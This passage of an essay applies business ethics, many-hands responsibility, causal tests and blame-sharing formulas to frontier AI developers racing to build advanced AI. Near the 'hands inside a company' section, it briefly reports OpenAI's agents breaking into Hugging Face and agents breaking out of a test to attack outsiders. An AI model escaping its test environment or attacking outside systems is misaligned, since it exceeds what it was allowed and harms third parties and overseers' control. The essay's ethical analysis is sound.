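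Someone defending only one company can also argue that the companies are in different positions. Google hurried in December 2022 because OpenAI had already released ChatGPT, while OpenAI had hurried because it feared what rivals might do. Reacting to something that has happened is easier to excuse than reacting to a guess. This argument stops the blame from going in a circle, but it leaves more of it with OpenAI.

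### Business as a game

The writer Albert Carr would have seen little need for excuses. In a 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, he compared business to poker. Nobody thinks the worse of poker because its players conceal their strength and deceive their friends, and Carr thought nobody should think the worse of business because its standards "differ from the prevailing tradition of morality in our society". In his view, an executive who obeys the law is playing properly. Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* collects the main passages of the article.

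If Carr is right, a developer may keep its plans secret or time a release to upstage a competitor. That seems fair to the competitor, which is playing the same game, but it is less clear why the rules should bind anyone else. Dees and Cramton imagine two people who invent a game of throwing knives from a tenth-floor window into a busy street, with rules that encourage them to aim at pedestrians. The players' consent doesn't make this acceptable. Poker is innocent largely because it is harmless to people who don't play, which isn't true of the AI race. A teaching outline of the article, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, adds that people can decline to play poker but can't easily opt out of business.

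The philosopher Norman Gillespie, whose reply to Carr is the subject of the lecture notes *Business Bluffing and the Business of Ethics*, held that people may be exempt from a duty if it demands too great a moral or personal sacrifice, or if the good it aims at requires virtually everyone to take part. A developer could cite the last exception as a reason not to pause alone for a year. It is a weaker reason to skip another week of testing, which makes that developer's own model safer whether or not others join in. Gillespie also insisted that these exceptions are part of ordinary morality, and that executives shouldn't appeal to special rules of business to block reform.

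Heath agrees with Carr that competition permits conduct that would be wrong elsewhere, but he asks what the competition is for. When one runner trains for four hours a day, the others have to train as hard, and they all end up working more for much the same result. Society encourages this because spectators benefit and training is usually healthy. Steroids put the same pressure on rivals but damage athletes' health, so competition permits training but not steroids.

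In markets, cutting prices or improving products is like training, while exploiting a market failure is like taking steroids. A company might, for example, push costs onto outsiders or take advantage of buyers' ignorance. In Hungary in 1994, some paprika makers improved the spice's colour by adding ground-up old paint, much of which contained lead. Other makers had to do the same to keep up, and after an epidemic of lead poisoning the government ordered all the paprika in the country taken off the shelves and destroyed.

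By Heath's test, an AI developer competes fairly when it hires better researchers or finds a cheaper way to train a model, however much that hurts a rival. Saving time by testing less is closer to adding the paint, because the developer gains the advantage while the public bears the risk. Heath thinks a company must "take the high road" even if it loses, though he allows that competitive pressure may provide "a legitimate excuse" for not doing so. He also argues that companies shouldn't oppose rules meant to correct market failures. By that standard, a developer that lobbies against mandatory audits, as OpenAI reportedly did, helps preserve the pressure it might later cite as an excuse.

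Heath admits that competition would probably prevent any company from following all of his rules in the near term. But Endörfer and Larue (2022) argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that his approach demands too little, because it fails to rule out significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market. A developer could therefore follow Heath's rules and still be to blame for harm.

### Is there anything to excuse?

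Some people think the race isn't wrong in the first place. Their most humane argument is that people will die because of delay. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a sixth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean ten million more deaths. A one-week delay would mean nearly 200,000 more, if it really held back every medical use by a week.

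Ten million people are about 0.12% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI could prevent all 60 million deaths, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Someone who thinks that the danger is tiny, or that more time would hardly reduce it, can reasonably conclude that the race saves lives. Someone who puts the danger above 10%, as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger does, could conclude this only if they believed that an extra year of safety work would remove very little of the danger.

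Others accept that rivalry speeds up AI but think the present pace is still about right. They argue that export controls and tariffs slow it down, and that developers have reason to be careful because a disaster would hurt them too. They also used to point out that companies weren't lobbying for rules to slow everyone down, as they would if they truly wanted a slower race. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for such a law, which weakens the argument, at least as it applies to Anthropic. The incentive to be careful is also weaker than it might seem, because a global catastrophe that killed a chief executive would also kill billions of people who had no shares in the company, and their deaths would be most of the harm.

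The argument about China is that a democratic lead matters more than the risks of haste. This could be a good justification if a Chinese lead were likely and disastrous, but only for as much speed as the United States needs to stay ahead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) attributes a similar plan to Anthropic, which is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 grants that this might be the best strategy if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, but considers it deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

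Developers whose leaders have called the pace dangerous can't easily use these arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in criminal law, people are reckless if they know of a risk and taking it is unjustified. Amodei also used the word in September, when he wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless". If the optimists are right, the risk was worth taking and Anthropic did no wrong by keeping up, but only by luck. A driver would be lucky in the same way if he sped past a school believing that children were about to come out, on a day when the school was closed. A developer whose leaders never thought the pace dangerous could use the optimists' argument more consistently, though it wouldn't then need to blame its rivals.

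## Why does blame seem to vanish when many contribute?

A developer can admit that pressure from rivals doesn't excuse it and still deny that the race is its fault. It can argue that it is one of many contributors and that the race would continue without it. Companies, officials and soldiers have all argued this way, and philosophers have been working on replies for decades.

### The problem of many hands

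The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in a 1980 article about governments that, because many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson rejected two quick solutions. One is to blame whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision. The other is to blame the whole organisation, but that treats an official who argued against a policy the same as the one who wrote it. He preferred to ask what each person had caused, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He didn't think officials could escape blame merely because someone else in their place would have done the same.

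Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. Programmers made errors in the software, engineers removed hardware that would have caught them, and managers were too confident in the machine. Hospital staff operated it without a clear warning that anything was wrong. Nissenbaum observed that the people closest to a harm often did not make the decisions behind it. She also thought people in computing had got used to excuses, such as treating bugs as inevitable or blaming the computer.

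AI involves even more people. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) lists data scientists, safety engineers, users, managers, manufacturers and regulators among those who might share responsibility for one AI accident.

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more strictly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). It arises when a group seems responsible for an outcome but no individual member is. To be blameworthy, a person must be capable of moral judgement, have done something wrong, have helped to cause the outcome, have known or been able to know what would happen, and have been free to act differently.

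A group can meet these conditions between its members while each member fails one of them. Suppose a mechanic at an airline notices a cracked part but has no authority to ground the aircraft. The manager who has the authority never hears about the crack. If the aircraft crashes, the airline had both the knowledge and the power to prevent it, but neither employee had both. (If the mechanic could have told the manager and didn't, there is no gap, because the mechanic is to blame for that.)

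This differs from not knowing who did what, which an inquiry with access to emails and test records can resolve. The documents from Musk's lawsuit have already resolved some of it for OpenAI's early years. But an inquiry can't help if it uncovers all the facts and still finds nobody who meets the conditions for blame.

### Do the developers meet the conditions?

Van de Poel and his colleagues use climate change as an example. Billions of people contribute to it, most of them by a tiny amount, and many have no practical alternative to driving to work. The AI race is different at the level of companies, where Karpf counts only "a handful" of participants.

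Each of the leading developers has helped cause the race, at least in the sense that others have sped up in response to it. Google changed its plans within days of ChatGPT's release. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, believes that Anthropic largely set off the current race towards recursive self-improvement and that OpenAI had to drop projects such as Sora, its video generator, to keep up, according to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), which relays Business Insider. Coxon had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI, so he was well placed to see how it reacted, but less well placed to know why Anthropic's leaders acted as they did.

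The developers also knew about the danger. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites that survey and quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Marks wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In the airline example, the people at the bottom had the knowledge and the people at the top had the power. If Marks is right, the people at the top of AI developers have both, so a gap is much less likely.

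OpenAI is a slightly harder case. Coxon wrote that many people there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Hours before he resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether "things are moving too fast" and wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Someone who hasn't taken in a danger is less to blame than someone who has and carries on. But the condition also covers what people could have known, and OpenAI's staff could have read the company's own warnings.

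Blame also depends on when a developer hurried. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, developers who hurried in 2023 gave up less useful time than those who hurried in 2026. That partly excuses the early race, although governments could have used extra time in 2023 to write rules, however little researchers learned.

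Freedom is the condition for blame that developers dispute. But in November Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If Anthropic would stop after changing its mind about the risk, then it is able to stop. He may mean that only the certainty of disaster would justify leaving the race. In that case Anthropic does have a choice, and its defence is that too much would be lost by stopping.

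The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that Anthropic is making little use of its freedom. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then add up to 12 weeks, which he thinks is like slowing down to 85 km/h.

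So the problem of many hands hardly applies to the frontier developers as companies. Each has contributed to the race, has known of the danger for years, and could have gone at least somewhat slower. It may be hard to work out how much of the blame each deserves, but that is a much less serious problem than finding nobody responsible.

### The hands inside a company

A company can meet all three conditions while the people who work for it, own it or supply it meet them to very different degrees. Coxon's case is useful because he described his reasons in public and colleagues replied.

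Coxon worked on pre-training, helping to make Anthropic's models more capable. He announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X, which reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

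His evidence has limits. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, since "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that colleagues sometimes showed excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China. On the other hand, he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money to say this. (He still owned shares in OpenAI.)

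Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Amodei then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The researcher who left, the safety lead who stayed and the chief executive agree about the danger, so the company doesn't have much of a knowledge gap.

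Individual researchers usually know more than they can control. A company can replace almost any one of them, and no junior researcher decides when to train the next model. But they can refuse particular tasks, raise objections or leave. A well-paid researcher with offers from other industries can leave more easily than one whose visa depends on the job. Safety researchers are in a more awkward position, because their work makes each model less dangerous but also helps the company justify building the next one.

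Managers can leave staff with no good option. The 2023 preprint of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, by Porter, Ryan and colleagues, argues that an engineer shouldn't have to deliver a product on time if that conflicts with a duty to make sure it is safe. The testers who had one week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks seem to have been in roughly this position. The leaders who set the deadline deserve more of the blame for any haste than the testers do.

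Boards have authority that most employees lack. Anthropic's board approved the end of its promise to pause, so its members can't easily say the decision was somebody else's. But a board's formal power may be greater than its real power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he was back within five days. Employees who were individually replaceable overruled the board by acting together, which is a reason to doubt employees who say they have no influence over the pace.

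Small shareholders come closest to a problem of many hands. Millions of people will own a little of Anthropic through pension funds without having chosen to, and selling their shares would have no noticeable effect. Large investors have more influence. Microsoft, for example, could negotiate terms when it first invested in OpenAI. Investors will also find it harder to plead ignorance, because companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks in a prospectus. Nolan expects those risks to include, perhaps, existential ones.

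Suppliers have unusual leverage. If one developer leaves the race, the others continue, but few could continue for long without advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy. Suppliers can reply that their products have thousands of harmless uses and that it isn't their job to supervise customers. This reply is reasonable for an electricity company, but weaker for a cloud provider that builds data centres to one developer's specifications. It is weaker still for Google, which supplies computing power to Anthropic, has invested in it and competes with it.

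The AI systems are involved too, since nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Some philosophers, beginning with Andreas Matthias in 2004, have argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can neither predict nor fully control what they do. Porter and colleagues don't think the machine can bear the responsibility instead, because they assume that AI systems can't choose to act differently and so aren't moral agents. Such a gap is plausible for the first incident of a new type. But after July 2026 every developer knew that agents might break out of a test and attack outsiders, so a company that gives similar agents similar opportunities can't call the next attack unforeseeable.

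### Five labs and one race

A developer who argues that its exit would change nothing is denying that it meets the causal condition for blame, not claiming ignorance or compulsion. The argument relies on overdetermination, which means that an outcome has more causes than it needed. Suppose that five labs are racing and that any two would be enough to keep the race going. If any one leaves, four remain and the race continues. Four would have to leave to end it.

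Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The race would have continued even if any one of the five labs had not taken part, so by this test none of them causes it. The test must be leaving something out, because those labs are the only ones racing.

The NESS test avoids this result. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the outcome. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the underlying idea, and Richard Wright named the test in 1985.

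1. Find a set of labs that are really racing and are enough to sustain the race. A and B are such a set.
2. Take A out of the set. B is left, and one lab can't race alone.
3. So A was necessary to that set, and A is a cause of the race.

One such set is enough to make A a cause, even though A is unnecessary to the larger set of A, B and C. The five labs form ten possible pairs, and each lab belongs to four of them, so all five are causes.

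Under this test, some developers aren't causes of the race. Imagine a sixth company, F, whose models are so weak that nobody hurries because of them. F isn't a necessary part of any set, so it isn't a cause, however fast it is trying to go. The real developers may also be less interchangeable than A to E. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respond only to one another, then a company such as Meta could be closer to F. The record of who reacted to whom can help show whether that is the case.

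Porter and colleagues recommend the NESS test for AI accidents, and stress that an actor need only be a cause of the outcome, not the sole or most important one. They also note in the preprint that the test can give the wrong answer when two events share a common cause. A falling barometer, for example, comes before a storm but doesn't produce it. Likewise, if investors' enthusiasm were making OpenAI and Google hurry independently, OpenAI's speed might look like a cause of Google's when it wasn't. We would then have to ask whether Google would slow down if OpenAI did. For December 2022 the answer is fairly clearly yes, because Google reorganised its plans in direct response to ChatGPT.

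The test also counts many parties as causes, including ASML and perhaps governments that failed to regulate. This is less of a problem than it seems, because being a cause is only one condition for blame. A company that sells flour to a poisoner is a cause of the poisoning without necessarily being to blame for it.

The claim that leaving would change nothing is also doubtful because most of the danger comes from the race's speed, which one lab's departure could affect. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm spends a smaller share of its resources on speed when there are fewer firms. If one of five labs left, the other four could therefore slow down, even though the race would continue. So a lab that leaves, or just slows down, may delay dangerous systems even if it can't prevent them.

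### Acts that harm only together

Derek Parfit would have rejected the claim even if a lab's exit changed nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, because the other shot would have killed him anyway. If only the separate effects of each act mattered, neither shooter would have harmed him. Parfit calls this way of thinking a mistake in moral mathematics. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

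In Parfit's best-known example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, the torturers leave the victims in agony. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that none of the torturers acts wrongly.

We then have to decide which acts belong to the set. Parfit says that the people who do harm together are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This works for the two shooters and excludes bystanders. It works less well for the five labs, because any four of them could end the race by leaving. There are five such groups of four, and no reason to blame one group rather than another. One natural fix is to include every lab that belongs to at least one of these groups, which again means all five.

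On Parfit's view, a lab may be right that its exit would change nothing and still be doing wrong. The usual objection is that if leaving the race won't help anyone, it is hard to see what reason a lab has to leave, a question Julia Nefsky presses in her work on collective harm. Frank Jackson concluded that in such cases the group acts wrongly while its individual members may not. His answer would leave the blame with a group of companies that has no board and can't decide anything, which is very close to blaming nobody.

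Shelly Kagan (2011) suggests that the problem can be avoided because people who contribute to a collective harm seldom know that they make no difference. They usually have a small chance of making a large difference, which can be reason enough to stop. In the five-lab example, A's exit ends the race only if exactly one other lab is still in it. If each of the other four independently stays with probability q, the chance of this is 4q(1 − q)³.

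| Chance that each other lab stays | Chance that A's exit ends the race |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 42% |

Even a 0.4% chance can matter when the stakes are high enough. If ending the race lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, A's exit would save about 300,000 lives on average. These figures are invented, and A's exit would have the same small chance of delaying AI's benefits, so the calculation can't show that A should leave.

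Nefsky replied that some collective harms have no exact threshold, so no single act has even a small chance of making a difference. That may be true of imperceptible increases in pain, but it is less convincing for a handful of companies whose leaders watch one another closely. Because they do, the assumption that the labs decide independently is also wrong. One developer's exit might encourage the others to slow down, or tempt them to take its customers and staff.

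### Taking part

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases accountability on a person's intention to do their part in a shared project, whether or not that part made a difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Kutz thinks each is still accountable for the destruction, because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

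Kutz's view fits a company's staff well. A researcher who trains a frontier model intends to help the company build it, even if a colleague would otherwise have done the work. On this view, Coxon had a good reason to leave Anthropic even if his departure didn't delay its next model at all. Those who stay are accountable for what the company does, but they aren't necessarily blameworthy, because its work might be justified.

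It fits the relation between companies less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic aren't carrying out a plan together, and each would be glad if the other failed. Kutz recognises that some harms have no common project behind them, as when drivers pollute the air without intending to do so together. In such cases he relies more on what people's conduct expresses about their attitude to those it harms.

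The developers may fall between the airmen and the drivers. Two boxers try to hurt each other, but they also both intend to hold a fight. Satya Nadella openly invited Google into such a contest when he launched the new Bing. A company that publicly welcomes the contest is easier to include in Kutz's account than one that joins reluctantly, as Anthropic says it did. But Anthropic still competes deliberately, and it knows that its rivals respond to its models.

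Critics object that Kutz counts people as complicit too easily. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued that accomplices are responsible because they make a difference through the people they help. If that is right, someone who joins in but contributes nothing isn't an accomplice. This objection would help an employee whose work nobody used, but not a frontier developer, because each lab does contribute under the NESS test.

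### When a real gap can arise

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees add a condition about choice to the causal test. They hold that an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's act was a cause of it under the NESS test and the agent had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to be a cause. The agent must have been able to avoid contributing to the outcome, which is a much easier condition to meet than having been able to prevent it.

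Lab A can't end the race by leaving, because B, C, D and E would continue it, but A would no longer belong to any of the pairs of labs that sustain it. So A is responsible for the race if it stays, and it can't defend itself by claiming that its exit would change nothing. A lab may still contribute after it leaves, though. If Anthropic closed and its researchers took its methods to OpenAI, Anthropic would still be a cause of later progress there, but probably less of one than if it kept building new models.

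Braham and van Hees don't think that somebody is always responsible. In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), about decisions by committees, they identify causal, normative and epistemic reasons why nobody might be. Applied to AI, these suggest three situations to look for:

- No developer has an option that makes it less likely to contribute. This is implausible as long as developers can stop training larger models.
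- No developer could have known where its conduct would lead. This might have been true when DeepMind's founders started work in 2010, but it wasn't true in 2026.
- Every developer has an alternative, but nobody could reasonably expect it to take it. Here the rival defence returns, because the cost of slowing down alone determines what it is reasonable to expect.

Only the last situation is likely to leave a gap, and whether it does depends on how much restraint is in question. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down for some weeks in 2026 and remained among the leaders, so it is reasonable to expect a developer to slow down for that long, and one that refuses is responsible for the harm this would have prevented. No developer has tried stopping alone for two years. If that is too much to ask of any of them, there may be no one to blame for the harm that only a two-year pause would have prevented,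 unless the developers are to blame for failing to arrange one together.

A common worry about this approach is that it rewards people for avoiding personal involvement in harm, even when that doesn't reduce the harm. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, he avoids contributing to the weapons, but the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist who will push the research further and probably faster. Williams thought that George's own commitments mattered and that a calculation of consequences couldn't explain why.

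Anthropic's founding argument is essentially the case for taking George's job. Amodei thinks the industry is safer with Anthropic in it. According to 凤凰网, he told CNN in September that the wrong people would end up controlling the technology if Anthropic went too slowly. Coxon rejects this argument. He thinks that Anthropic's leaders use consequentialism to justify working at the frontier, and that people shouldn't join a race even if it is inevitable.

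If Amodei is right about the consequences, Anthropic has a serious reason to stay in the race, and Coxon would have to explain why avoiding complicity matters more than a safer outcome. But a developer can't argue both that its presence makes its rivals safer and that its exit would change nothing. If it has no effect on its rivals, it loses its best reason for taking part, and if its effect is large enough to make them safer, it could also be making them faster.

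## How could shares of blame be worked out?

If several developers are to blame for the race, each one's share could be worked out with a formula or by weighing several criteria. Computer scientists have proposed formulas that calculate shares of blame from simple assumptions about a group. Philosophers who write about sweatshops and climate change have proposed criteria such as foresight and ability to pay, which require more judgement but cover more of what people care about.

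### How close each lab came to deciding the outcome

Most tests of causation give a yes-or-no answer. Under the NESS test, for example, every lab that helps to sustain the race is a cause. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern instead measure degrees of responsibility. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party's own act decisive.

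Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1.

Suppose a leading lab, L, and two followers, F and G, are all in an AI race. The race needs L and at least one follower, because the followers would have nobody to chase without L, and L would have no reason to hurry if neither follower were close behind.

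1. If L stopped, the race would end without any other change. For L, k is 0, and its degree of responsibility is 1/(0 + 1) = 1.
2. If F stopped, L and G would carry on. F's choice becomes decisive only if G stops too, so k is 1 and F's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
3. G is in the same position as F, so its degree of responsibility is also 1/2.

These numbers add up to 2. The formula measures how far each lab was from being able to end the race by itself, and several labs can be equally close. It doesn't divide a total among them, so the numbers needn't add up to 1. In a race of five labs that any two could sustain, three of a lab's rivals would have to leave before it could end the race by leaving. Each lab's degree of responsibility would then be 1/4, and the total would be 5/4.

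The formula fits ordinary judgement fairly well, at least in the laboratory. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado with a game in which groups counted triangles. The formula predicted people's assignments of responsibility to the players better than either a simple test of whether the result depended on each player or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right answer.

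Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. A party's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought he was as likely as anyone else to have it, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

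Suppose F knew that L would race but thought there was a 50% chance that G would stay out. F's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if G raced and 1 if G stayed out. F's degree of blame is therefore 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3/4. If F had been certain that G would race, F's degree of blame would have been 1/2.

A developer could therefore lower its score by assuming the worst about its rivals. A possible remedy comes from another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, and his patient dies. The doctor has no blame if he is judged by his own beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that he should have known about the side effects and checked the patient's blood pressure. F's blame could likewise depend on what it would have believed about G after making reasonable enquiries, such as asking G.

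### Dividing a group's blame

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a case where judging people one at a time seems to go wrong. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Nobody expected his own choice to matter, so a method that counts only what each could change by himself gives each almost no blame, even though the group is clearly to blame.

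Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the fishermen could have done together, and how hard it would have been. If no two of them spoke the same language, coordination was nearly impossible and they deserve little blame. If they could easily have arranged fines or sensors, they deserve a lot. Their blame depends on whether they could feasibly have coordinated, not on whether they wanted to. By this standard, a developer's reluctance to talk to its rivals doesn't reduce its blame.

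The calculation first gives every possible group of parties a score for how much less likely the group could have made the bad outcome, reduced to allow for the sacrifice required. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, then divides the full group's score among its members. If the parties join a group one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score by joining, taken over every possible order.

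In the race between labs L, F and G, L could stop it alone, and F and G could stop it together. If we leave out beliefs and costs for now, a group that could stop the race scores 1 and any other group scores 0. The three labs can join a group in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Lab that raises the score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| L, F, G | L |
| L, G, F | L |
| F, L, G | L |
| G, L, F | L |
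| F, G, L | G |
| G, F, L | F |

L makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its share is 4/6, or 2/3. F and G each make the difference in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. These shares do add up to 1, because exactly one lab makes the difference in each order. Scoring groups by whether they could sustain the race, instead of whether they could stop it, gives the same shares.

Costs can change the shares a good deal. Friedenberg and Halpern multiply a group's score by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of acting differently and N sets how heavily costs count. Suppose stopping would cost L half of N, while F and G could stop at no real cost. L now scores 1/2, whether alone or with one follower, but any group that contains both followers scores 1. If the labs are added in the order L, F, G, then L adds 1/2, F adds nothing and G adds the other 1/2. Averaging over all six orders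 gives each lab a share of 1/3.

In this example, the rival defence cuts the share of a leader that would lose a great deal by stopping from 2/3 to 1/3, and the followers, who would have lost little by stopping, get the difference. If F and G together would lose as much as L, every group's score would halve, the total blame would fall to 1/2, and the shares would be 1/3 for L and 1/12 each for F and G. So a developer using this defence has to estimate how much both it and the others would lose by stopping.

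Friedenberg and Halpern justify the Shapley value with three requirements: the shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, renaming the parties must not change the shares, and a party that contributes more to the blame of every group must not end up with less. Only the Shapley value meets all three. The requirement that the shares add up is the easiest to doubt. In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine. Nobody can say how much of the flavour each ingredient contributes, and he thought the blame for what a group does may be equally hard to divide.

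A party can also have a share of the blame even if it did nothing wrong. In another example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that all its members think should pass. One member voted for the bill but could also have put pressure on the others, so her degree of blame, judged by her own beliefs, is still about 0.022, out of 0.157 for the committee. A developer that slowed down alone but didn't try to persuade its rivals might be in her position.

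### What the numbers leave out

Neither method takes account of intentions, so L's share is the same whether it raced for profit or to stop a careless rival from winning. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out both intentions and the alternatives that a party had. They write that President Truman was certainly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires knowing what else he could have done and what would have followed. The simple version of the three-lab example also ignores what each lab knew and what it would have lost by stopping, though the fuller methods can include both.

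It is also hard to know which companies are L, F and G. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were roughly level on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. If either company could have kept the race going without the other, neither is L. If any two of the three labs were enough to sustain the race, L's share would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, even if its conduct stayed the same. The arithmetic shows what follows from an account of the race, but people who disagree about who drives the race will put different numbers into it.

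### Sweatshops and shared responsibility

The political theorist Iris Marion Young doubted that blame was the right response to injustices that arise from the ordinary conduct of many people. Her main example was the clothing industry, where sweatshop owners say competitors constantly try to undercut them and they can stay in business only by keeping wages low. Young thought this was often plausible. The exporters who place orders with the owners are under pressure too, and poor countries compete for the factories.

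In her work on sweatshops, Iris Marion Young blamed managers who broke labour laws and governments that had no excuse for failing to enforce them. But she argued that everyone whose actions contribute to the system, including shoppers and even the workers, also has a forward-looking responsibility to help change it. Mattias Gunnemyr explains in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020) that, in her theory, people acquire this responsibility by taking part in the system, while their power, privilege, interest and ability to act collectively determine what they should do about it. He thinks taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the responsibility. If he is right, a government may have to help restrain the AI race even if it did nothing to encourage it.

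Young also warned that people who feel accused tend to look for someone else to accuse, which describes the AI developers well. But her case against blame is weaker for the AI race than for sweatshops. Nobody can trace a particular worker's low wages to a particular shopper's purchase, but there are only a handful of AI companies, and their emails and release dates are partly public, so we can often trace who reacted to whom. Young's criteria for deciding who should do the most are still useful, particularly for governments and investors.

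### Who should pay for climate change?

Vanderheiden writes in *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* that disagreement over who should pay for climate change, how much and why is the main obstacle to an effective international agreement. The debate is mostly about costs, but much of it concerns who did what in the past and what they knew.

In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, the political philosopher David Miller (2008) accepts only in part the popular view that the countries that have emitted most should now pay most. He argues that before about 1985 countries had no good reason to believe that their emissions would cause harmful warming, so they don't deserve blame for those emissions. A polluter who couldn't have foreseen the damage may still have to clean it up, but Miller thinks that early emissions did fairly little damage by themselves. He estimates that emissions up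 to 1985 would have warmed the world by at most 1°C, and most of the harm comes from later emissions. By the mid-1980s, however, it was clear that countries needed an agreement, and Miller holds that those that carried on regardless were causing a form of harm and should pay a heavier share.

The AI race has no agreed equivalent of 1985, but 2023 is a reasonable candidate. The public letter asking for a six-month pause came out that March, and in May Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. With that date, Miller's test assigns little blame to DeepMind's founders for starting the company in 2010, fairly little to OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT in 2022, and a lot to xAI, which Musk announced four months after signing the letter.

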